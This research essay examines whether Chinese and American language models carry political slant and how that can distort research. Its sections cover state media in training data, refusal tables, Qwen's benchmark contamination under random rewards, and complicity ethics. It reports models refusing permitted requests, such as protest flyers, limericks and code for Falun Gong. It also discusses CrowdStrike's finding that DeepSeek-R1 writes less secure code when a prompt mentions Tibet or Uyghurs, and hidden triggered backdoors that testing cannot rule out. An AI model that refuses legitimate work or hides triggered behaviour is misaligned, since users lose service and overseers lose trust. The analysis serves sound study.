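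*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that R1's censorship can be changed but is not easy to remove. Some groups have retrained R1. Others have removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship, and report that the model kept most of its ability. Retraining a model as large as R1, with nearly 700 billion parameters, costs more than most university groups can afford. They would usually have to rely on a version altered by someone else, and check both whether it answers and whether its answers are accurate.

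## Whether models from democracies are different in kind

Most tests of censorship in Chinese models use American models as the baseline. These tests show whether Chinese models are more restricted, but not whether American models are free of state influence. American developers also train on text from the Chinese internet, and their own government can put pressure on them.

A model has *inherited slant* if it learned a government's views from text the developer collected, without anyone asking the developer to promote them. It has *ordered slant* if a government required the developer to build in its views or leave out facts. A developer can also choose a slant on its own. Any of these could produce the same sentence praising Xi Jinping, so researchers cannot identify the cause from a model's answers alone.

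### Chinese state media in the training text

The fullest evidence of inherited slant comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), which reports six studies, five of them on China.

The team first collected text that the Chinese state had written or selected: about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought. It then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the subject.

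The matching documents outnumbered those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1 when the team counted state text by its wording and Wikipedia text by its web address. When the team counted both by wording, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking official websites.

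OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team looked for memorised phrases. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state text, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five models from the two companies did so for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state text was probably in the models' training data, but memorising a slogan does not necessarily make a model favour the view behind it.

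To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. After 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, its description of China had changed from an autocracy to a democracy.

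Government scripts explain only part of this change. Unscripted news from state-controlled media also made the model more favourable, and so did ordinary Chinese web pages, though less strongly. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the new text came last in training, and later training tends to have more influence. The 80 percent figure measures only how often GPT-4o judged the new answer more favourable, not by how much.

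### The same question in two languages

If GPT and Claude learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each was originally in. The assistants judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it only about half the time.

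The team then used AI models as judges to compare four models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the stronger effect. The pattern also held for questions that real people asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

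The sixth study covered 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language, so its media probably supply much of the training text in that language. The less free a country's press was, the more often answers in its own language were more favourable to its government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English ones were slightly more so. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other relevant ways, such as how much independent writing their citizens put online.

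Companies had retired most of the models in the article by the time it appeared, so the team repeated its tests on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the findings held, including the link with press freedom when the team tested GPT-5.5. Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website. But the researchers gave the newer models an extra instruction to continue the text and allowed them answers four times as long. They counted a match anywhere in the answer, so some of the increase may come from the method.

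*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) offers a rival explanation for the difference between languages. It argues that geopolitical bias comes from the training that follows pretraining, and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. Both explanations could be partly right. The Llama experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but not how much of the slant in GPT or Claude comes from state media.

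Chatbots that search the web can also pick up state media after training. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that many leading Western news outlets charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free. Chatbots therefore often send users to state media. A researcher who runs a downloaded model without a search tool avoids this problem, but not the problem of state media in the training text.

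### Refusals to criticise foreign governments

American models may also decline to criticise governments that punish criticism at home. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reports a test of ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek. The Board is a panel of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta funds it through a trust that the company does not control. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and Meta's own model did not do well in the test.

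Working in English from an internet address in Australia, the researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about various leaders and institutions. Five of the places they chose actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive group and 14 percent of those about the permissive group. The average conceals very large differences between models:

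| Model | Developer | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the Board's text. A separate table on Taiwan contradicts several of them, apparently because someone mixed up the models' names. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast are the same in both, so they are the safest to use.

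A model's country of origin did not reliably predict these refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than either DeepSeek model, while two other American models never refused. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be biased training data, the way companies train models to behave, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that neither this test nor the Nature article shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American developers.

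Refusals did not closely follow local law, though some mentioned it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, but a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer criticizing President Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces its laws against such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, where criticism is legal, compared with 7.5 percent for the rest of the permissive group. The models may have learned to refuse more requests about places that often appear in political disputes, whatever the law there.

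A model's origin made much more difference on questions of opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 clear answers about China's leaders and institutions, all of them favourable. The favourable share was 84 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 2 percent for Grok 4 Fast and 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave only 31 clear answers. Claude did not defend Xi, although it would not write a flyer against him.

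### Differences between developers in the same country

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues examined political values more broadly in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. The final version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, more than a year after the first preprint.

In late 2024, the team had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In new conversations, they showed each model its own descriptions and asked how positively each one portrayed the person. This avoids asking models directly about their politics, which tends to produce inconsistent answers. The team labelled each person with political positions, such as support for human rights, and averaged the ratings for each position.

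Western models were more positive than others about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The only two models from the Arab world differed most from the rest. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American ones answering in English. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models preferred were mostly Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders.

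Models from the same country also differed noticeably in their politics, even though their developers were under the same law. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok was more positive about those who stressed national sovereignty and central authority. Of the Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu builds mainly for the home market.

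The study establishes that the choice of model can affect politically sensitive work, but it does not establish whether a model's slant was inherited from its training text, ordered by a government or chosen by the developer. A developer's region affects its training text, the languages it supports and the rules it must follow, and the team had too little information about how companies built the models to separate these effects. The models are also two years old.

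Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, doubts that a neutral model is possible. In an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), he said that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always has to choose what to emphasise. He compared models to newspapers, whose freedom democracies protect without requiring neutrality, and suggested that governments should prevent AI monopolies and let developers differ.

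### Pressure from the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

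The order sets a condition for selling to the government, so a company that ignores it can still offer its model to everyone else. Sellers can comply by disclosing material such as their hidden instructions and test results. The order could still affect other users, since a company may find it easier to sell the government and the public the same model. Before the order, Buyl and colleagues warned that rules requiring neutrality are open to political abuse, because those in power can decide what counts as neutral. The order gives some support to that warning by naming one side's ideas as the chief danger.

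In 2026, the government also began to control which models companies could release. A June executive order proposed a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that it created no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its two newest models for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

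The known demands were about access to powerful models, not what those models say about politics. Outsiders cannot easily check whether there were other demands. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company that needs official approval for its next model also has a reason to avoid annoying officials, even if nobody asks it to change an answer.

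### Kind or degree?

People who see a difference in kind point first to the law. China's content rules require developers to suppress some true material, while American developers have no such duty. If US officials ordered a developer to suppress criticism of the president, it could challenge the order in an independent court under the First Amendment, and newspapers could report the dispute. A Chinese developer has no comparable protection, because Chinese courts and newspapers answer to the Communist Party.

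Developers also differ in how freely they can correct a model. Anthropic can respond to the Nature article by retraining Claude to stop favouring the Chinese government in Chinese. DeepSeek could break Chinese law by making the same correction. Publicity has already led American companies to act. Waight and colleagues mention that Google suspended Gemini's images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, and that xAI admitted that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a political topic. Both companies had caused the faults themselves, and no law prevented them from fixing them.

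Several results are what one would expect from ordered slant. Pan and Xu found that refusals differed more between Chinese and American models than between languages, which inherited slant alone would not easily explain. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in Chinese, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99 percent of the prompts. The Oversight Board's opinion questions produced a similar contrast. These results do not prove that the slant was ordered, since DeepSeek may simply have trained on more state media than OpenAI did.

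Those who see a difference of degree reply that governments can influence developers without a censorship law. Officials can withhold contracts or delay a release, and a company may adjust its model in advance to avoid trouble. Courts and newspapers offer little protection against a demand that stays secret. The cause of a slant also may not matter to a researcher. A political scientist who uses Claude to assess Chinese leaders in Chinese may get distorted results even if nobody ordered the distortion. The comparison of languages and the Board's refusal rates support this view, because they show state-friendly behaviour in American models, sometimes more of it than in Chinese ones.

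If Waight and colleagues are right, Claude's answers in Chinese reflect the Chinese government's control of its own press, whose effects reached an American model through the web. That is a reason to test Claude before using it for research on China, but it does not show whether the American government controls Anthropic as the Chinese government controls DeepSeek.

The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The models' answers differ by degree, and the models' ranking changes with the language and the task. Their developers' legal positions differ in kind, because only the Chinese developers are legally required to suppress political facts and have no independent court to appeal to. That difference depends on what governments do, so it could shrink. If US officials secretly made a model's release depend on its political answers, the developer could still sue, but if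 it complied, reporters and researchers might never learn about the condition.

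## Whether a model's origin can distort research results

How much a model's origin matters depends on what the model does in the study. A model that repeats its government's position on Taiwan can still extract melting points from journal articles well, because the political slant doesn't affect the numbers. The same slant could change the findings of a study of protest movements.

### Five uses of a model in research

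Michaelov and colleagues sorted studies by their aims, but the model's job is a better guide to where its training could affect a result:

| The model's job | How its training could distort the result | When political censorship matters |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | The findings may hold for one developer's models and not for others | When the study concerns political answers, refusals or values |
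| Annotator or judge of texts | Errors on one subject can look like a real difference between groups of texts | When the texts cover subjects that the government censors |
| Simulated respondent, standing in for people in a survey | The developer's training may replace the views of the people | When the questions touch on politics or authority |
| Coding assistant | Faulty code can spoil an analysis or expose data | Rarely, though one security study found an effect |
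| Base for training experiments | Earlier training can change how the model responds to new training | Rarely |

A model's slant can be useful to researchers. Someone who studies Chinese censorship, for example, needs a censored model. When a slant does distort results, the distortion is probably hardest to notice if the model was used to label texts, because readers of the study see only the totals.

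### An invented example: counting police violence

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether news reports mention police violence as often for protests in China as for protests in Indonesia. She has 1,000 articles about each country and asks a model whether each one describes police using force. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 400 of the articles about each country actually do.

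The model labels every Indonesian article correctly. It does worse on China:

| Articles about China | Refused | Labelled "force" | Labelled "no force" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 that describe force | 120 | 224 | 56 |
| 600 that do not | 30 | 0 | 570 |

If she treats the refusals as missing data, she has 850 labelled articles about China, of which the model marked 224 as describing force. She therefore reports that 26 percent of the articles about China describe force, compared with 40 percent for Indonesia, a difference that exists only in the model's labels.

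More generally, let *p* be the true share of articles describing force, *r*₁ the refusal rate for those articles, *r*₀ the refusal rate for the rest, and *m* the share of answered "force" articles that the model mislabels. If it never makes the opposite mistake, the reported share is

*p*(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀)].

When *m* is zero and the two refusal rates are equal, this reduces to *p*. In that case, refusals shrink the sample without biasing it. They introduce bias when the model refuses more often because of the thing the researcher is counting.

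An ordinary accuracy check would probably reassure her. Across both countries, the model mislabelled 56 of the 1,850 articles, so it was 97 percent accurate.

Real models may do much better than this one, since labelling is similar to summarising and translating, and Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when DeepSeek-R1 did those tasks.

### Moral judgments in nine languages

A study from May 2026 provides evidence of a modest effect. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models rate how acceptable various actions were on a scale of 1 to 5, in nine languages. Some of the actions, such as bribery, tax evasion or civil disobedience, involved institutions, while others, such as deceiving a friend, were private matters.

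DeepSeek V3 was the only Chinese model. In an exploratory analysis, Powdthavee compared it with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The average ratings in the first of two experiments were:

| Scenarios | DeepSeek | Four Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Institutional, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Private, in Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |

DeepSeek was stricter about institutional scenarios, mainly in Mandarin, and more lenient about private ones. In the second experiment, it was again stricter about institutional scenarios in Mandarin. A randomly chosen Western rating would be higher than a randomly chosen DeepSeek rating about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The other two differences were too small to be clear.

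Powdthavee thinks this pattern reflects political content moderation in Mandarin. That fits what other researchers have found, but results from a single Chinese model cannot show whether the cause is Chinese regulation or something specific to DeepSeek. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek's 600 Mandarin ratings of institutional scenarios covered only 30 scenarios. Like the political scientist in the example, Powdthavee excluded refusals, but they made up only 1.29 percent of the planned answers.

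The study mainly tested whether moral judgments differ more between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions. Across all nine languages, the correlation in the second experiment was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance. Without Chinese, it rose to 0.52. Powdthavee attributes the anomaly in the Chinese results partly to DeepSeek's moderation and partly to a tendency of all the leading models, Chinese ones included, to give Western-leaning answers in Mandarin. He removed Chinese after seeing the data, so the higher figure needs a new test. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about using a model's answers in Mandarin as a substitute for the views of Chinese people.

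### Models that improved with random rewards

The best-documented distortion has nothing to do with politics. It comes from experiments that train models to solve mathematics problems.

These experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program gives each of the model's attempts a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers often run them on Qwen, which is good at mathematics.

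Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. They then tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| An answer matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

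Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they gave Qwen almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and Olmo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewards were random or wrong. The team also tried two training methods that other researchers had recently proposed, and both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other families. Someone who tested a new method only on Qwen could therefore credit it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

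Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math often writes as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28 percent when they did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

They suggest this is possible because the training algorithm caps how far one update can raise a token's probability, for example at 20 percent above its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. If they are right, random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already prefers.

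### Memorised test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai, found a less flattering explanation, memorisation. Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data, so the team looked for signs of memorisation by giving each model the first 60 percent of every MATH-500 problem and asking it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent.

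Qwen completed none of the problems in a test published after the model's release. MATH-500 was very probably in Qwen's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. The problems may have come from public websites that list them with their solutions.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. Qwen also learned more from correct rewards than Llama did, so it seems to be better at arithmetic as well as contaminated. Shao and colleagues found similar results on a 2025 competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. There, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

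*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to certain middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which trigger the recall of memorised answers. The team could strengthen or suppress this recall by turning particular components up or down. They found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or Olmo. Two of the authors work at Alibaba, which has little to gain from this finding.

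Other researchers doubt that contamination explains everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ as well. The Llama result is more important because QwQ also comes from the Qwen team. The paper also argues that the cap on updates makes a model more certain of its answers but cannot by itself explain the improvement. The task matters too, since spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle in *Mirage or Method?* (2025).

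Olmo provides the strongest evidence against a purely contamination-based account. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two copies of Olmo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective, task-focused text. They trained both on identical responses to newly generated arithmetic problems, with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later copy, that copy gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. When the responses came from the earlier copy, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. A few runs did far better, with one reaching 80 percent accuracy.

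Random rewards can improve a model's performance on problems it has never seen, if its earlier training has prepared it. Mao and colleagues needed copies of Olmo saved during training for their experiment, and outsiders cannot repeat it on Qwen without similar copies of that model.

Qwen's unusual behaviour affects more than experiments with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for some of the questions. With 40 percent reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on MATH-500, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed. A researcher could conclude that wrong rewards are almost harmless or that they ruin training, depending on which model they used.

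These errors don't depend on Alibaba being Chinese, because any developer that collects text from the web can pick up test questions by accident. Wu and colleagues note that removing them all is hard. A rule against Chinese models would have prevented these particular errors, but so would testing on a second model family, which would also catch the same problem in an American model.

### Less secure code

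Political training may also affect work that has little to do with politics. The main evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 and changed only the opening instruction, which specified whom the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of that instruction.

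R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the instruction included no such detail, and 27.2 percent of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the code.

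CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Party's line may have taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

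There are reasons to be careful with the figures. CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises one on the page that reports the results. It also tested Western models but published their rates only for instructions without trigger words, so a commentary in Lawfare could only assume that their rates with trigger words "were not as bad". Each version of the instruction produced 250 programs, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. The Tibet rate is also the highest of 121, so it is likely to overstate the true effect. An AI model did the scoring, and its scores matched a human reviewer's on 91 percent of a sample of 85.

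The finding still matters to some researchers. In a further experiment, R1 built a Uyghur community website with an administration page that anyone could open, exposing users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws in a football fan club's website were much milder. A research team that asks R1 to build a survey site for Uyghur exiles could therefore put its participants at risk. But CrowdStrike measured security and did not check whether R1 makes more mistakes in other tasks, such as statistical analysis.

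The smaller Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 often showed the effect more strongly. Naseh and colleagues found very little censorship in the distilled models, so a derivative model might pass a test for political refusals and still write worse code for certain groups.

### Why tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour

CrowdStrike found the effect because it could guess which words to try. If a developer deliberately trained a *hidden triggered behaviour* into a model, the cue could be anything, such as a company's name, a date or a meaningless string of characters.

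There are too many possible cues to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. At a million tests a second, testing every sequence would take about 300 billion years.

Testing a sample of prompts can't rule out a hidden cue that triggers bad answers. If *n* randomly chosen prompts produce no bad answers, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate of bad answers to such prompts is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean answers, the rate is probably below one in a thousand. This is useful for ordinary faults, but a model with a cue that always works and almost never appears by chance would pass the test. Examining a model's internal activity can help, though this too is easier when the examiner knows which behaviour to look for.

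No state is publicly known to have planted a hidden triggered behaviour in a released Chinese model. CrowdStrike's result is the closest, but CrowdStrike considers a deliberate plan unlikely. The absence of a known case is weak reassurance, since a well-made trigger would be hard to discover. The same is true of every other model whose training data is secret, including American ones.

Less sinister behaviour can also go unnoticed until someone asks about the right subject. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked several models 50 questions about Meta. Meta's chatbot, which runs on Llama 4, answered very differently from the others, but the downloadable Llama 4 did not. Their method can confirm a suspected slant on a chosen subject, but they say no test could list every slant a model might have.

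### Checking a result

The most useful precaution is to repeat the main result on models from unrelated developers, which Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both recommend for training experiments. The models also need separate ancestry. Agreement between Qwen2.5 and QwQ is weak evidence because the same team made both, and a Qwen model trained by distillation from a DeepSeek model is not independent of either one. Qwen, Llama and Olmo would make a better set, and small versions of each can keep the cost down.

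Models from unrelated developers may share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. A panel of models therefore cannot replace human checks. For mathematics and coding, problems written after the models' release provide another check, because the models cannot have memorised them.

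The other precaution is to test the model on the subjects the study depends on, in the language the study uses. The political scientist in the example should check a separate sample for each country. Among 100 articles describing police use of force in China, she would expect 30 refusals and 14 wrong labels, which she could not have seen from the overall accuracy of 97 percent. She should also report refusals as a finding instead of dropping them.

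She could then swap the country and place names in the same articles and see whether the labels change. If "police beat protesters in Chengdu" and "police beat protesters in Surabaya" get different labels, the model is reacting to the place. She could run this test without a second model and without knowing how the developer trained the first.

When two models disagree, comparing them does not show which is right. The researcher would need to label the articles they disagree on by hand, or limit her claim to what both models support. If a training method works only on Qwen, she can claim only that it works on Qwen.

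## Whether using a model makes a researcher answerable for its developer

Suppose a chemist uses Qwen to extract melting points from journal articles. She checks a sample by hand, repeats the work with Olmo and finds that the numbers are right. A colleague may still object that she has helped a company that trains its models to avoid discussing the Chinese government's killing of protesters in 1989. The objection is about *complicity*, or moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

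People who raise this objection may have either of two wrongs in mind. The first is the developer training a model to hide or falsify political facts. The second is what the Chinese government does with its police, prisons and army, to which the developer at most contributes. The chemist is one step away from the first wrong and two from the second. Someone who thinks a company does nothing wrong by obeying its country's censorship law will see no complicity in the first case.

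### Taking part in a wrong and contributing to one

In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine explains that most people assume they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects both assumptions, because a group can do terrible things while each member truthfully says that their own part changed nothing. One of his examples is the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, which involved so many planes that the city would have burned even if one pilot had stayed at home. In his book chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) still holds each bomber accountable for the firestorm, because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

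Kutz's test is therefore whether someone means to do their part in a shared project. Pauer-Studer (2018) discusses two of his harder cases in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. An engineer designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on a technology that the US Defense Department funds and that will probably end up in weapons. Both might say they are only doing their jobs. Kutz answers that their work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so both are complicit.

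Pauer-Studer thinks this answer depends too much on psychology, because some people can ignore the purpose of their work without any inner conflict. She would ask whether a person's innocent description of their job is coherent, given the principles of the institution they work for.

The chemist passes both tests because she takes no part in what Alibaba does and her profession doesn't depend on Alibaba's rules. A researcher who works for Alibaba, or runs a joint project with it, is much closer to the engineer.

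Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin ask instead about cause and effect. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of their 2013 book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. This sets a low threshold, but they also think complicity comes in degrees and can be justified. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, explains that a complicit person "has a case to answer". Oskar Schindler contributed to the German war effort, but he had a good answer because he was also saving Jews from the Holocaust.

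Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for blame, which in simpler letters is

blame = (*R* × *W* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*).

*W* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R*, for responsibility, depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows which excuses work. Acting under duress makes *R* zero and removes all blame, whereas merely disliking the wrongdoer's aims makes only *S* zero, so the person can still bear blame for the contribution.

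The size of a contribution depends partly on its *centrality*, which is the share of the possible ways the wrong could happen, weighted by their probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose an assassin succeeds nine times in ten, and a back-up who never misses fires only if the first one fails. The back-up's centrality is 0.1. People who are easy to replace have low centrality. A contribution also counts for less if many other people's decisions come between it and the wrong.

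### What adoption gives the developer

Applying this test requires knowing what a developer gains when researchers use its models. The developer earns nothing from a download. The blogger gleech doubts that foreigners help China at all by running Chinese models on their own machines, "except in prestige".

At least one developer expects its free models to bring it prestige and help sell its paid services. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that Zixuan Li, product director at Z.ai, told Reddit users that openness creates "a much larger market for our premium enterprise services".

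Luong (2026) makes the fullest case that adoption matters. *Two Loops*, Luong's paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two feedback loops. In the first, people download open models, improve them and publish the results, which attracts more users and more improvements. Laboratories save money by building on each other's models, companies adapt them to narrow tasks, and a popular model helps a new developer attract staff, investors and customers. In the second loop, Chinese factories and robots run small models and produce data that developers can use to build better ones.

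The evidence for adoption is strong, with Luong counting more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. The evidence that foreign users improve Chinese models is much weaker, because most of Luong's examples of the first loop are Chinese companies using each other's work. ByteDance, for instance, fine-tuned a Qwen model to caption videos, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Luong says that Chinese models benefit from feedback and contributions from around the world, but does not measure how much. The share price of the developer MiniMax, another example, doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong, but that does not show that downloads were the reason. The second loop runs through Chinese industry, so a university in Toronto adds little to it.

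Adoption has not yet brought Chinese developers many foreign customers either. Luong cites an estimate that American models received 93 percent of visits to language-model websites in August 2025. ChinaFile, citing the financial services company Ramp, reports that only about 0.1 percent of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Luong also repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but according to ChinaFile, he was speaking only of start-ups that approach his firm. Many companies may use these models without paying their developers.

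Researchers probably help a developer most through what they publish. When hundreds of papers use Qwen, it becomes the model other people expect to see. Alibaba's engineers can also read those papers, and one that explains a flaw in Qwen or a better way to train it helps them more than a download does. But other developers can read it too. Megvii, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist for its role in state surveillance, could use a published training method whether its inventor worked with Qwen or Llama.

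### Downloading, citing, publishing and paying

The two theories give different results for different uses of a model:

| What the researcher does | Is it taking part, in Kutz's sense? | How large is the contribution, in Lepora and Goodin's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights | No | Almost none |
| Cites the model | No | Small, but larger if the author promotes the model |
| Pays for the developer's service | Usually not, since a customer need not share the seller's project | Direct, but small and easy to avoid |
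| Publishes a derivative | Possibly, if the researcher knowingly passes on censored answers | Small for the developer's work, but large for any censorship in the derivative |

Downloading Qwen contributes practically nothing to China's censorship, because Alibaba would have to meet the country's content rules even if no foreigner ever used the model. Each download is also only one among hundreds of millions.

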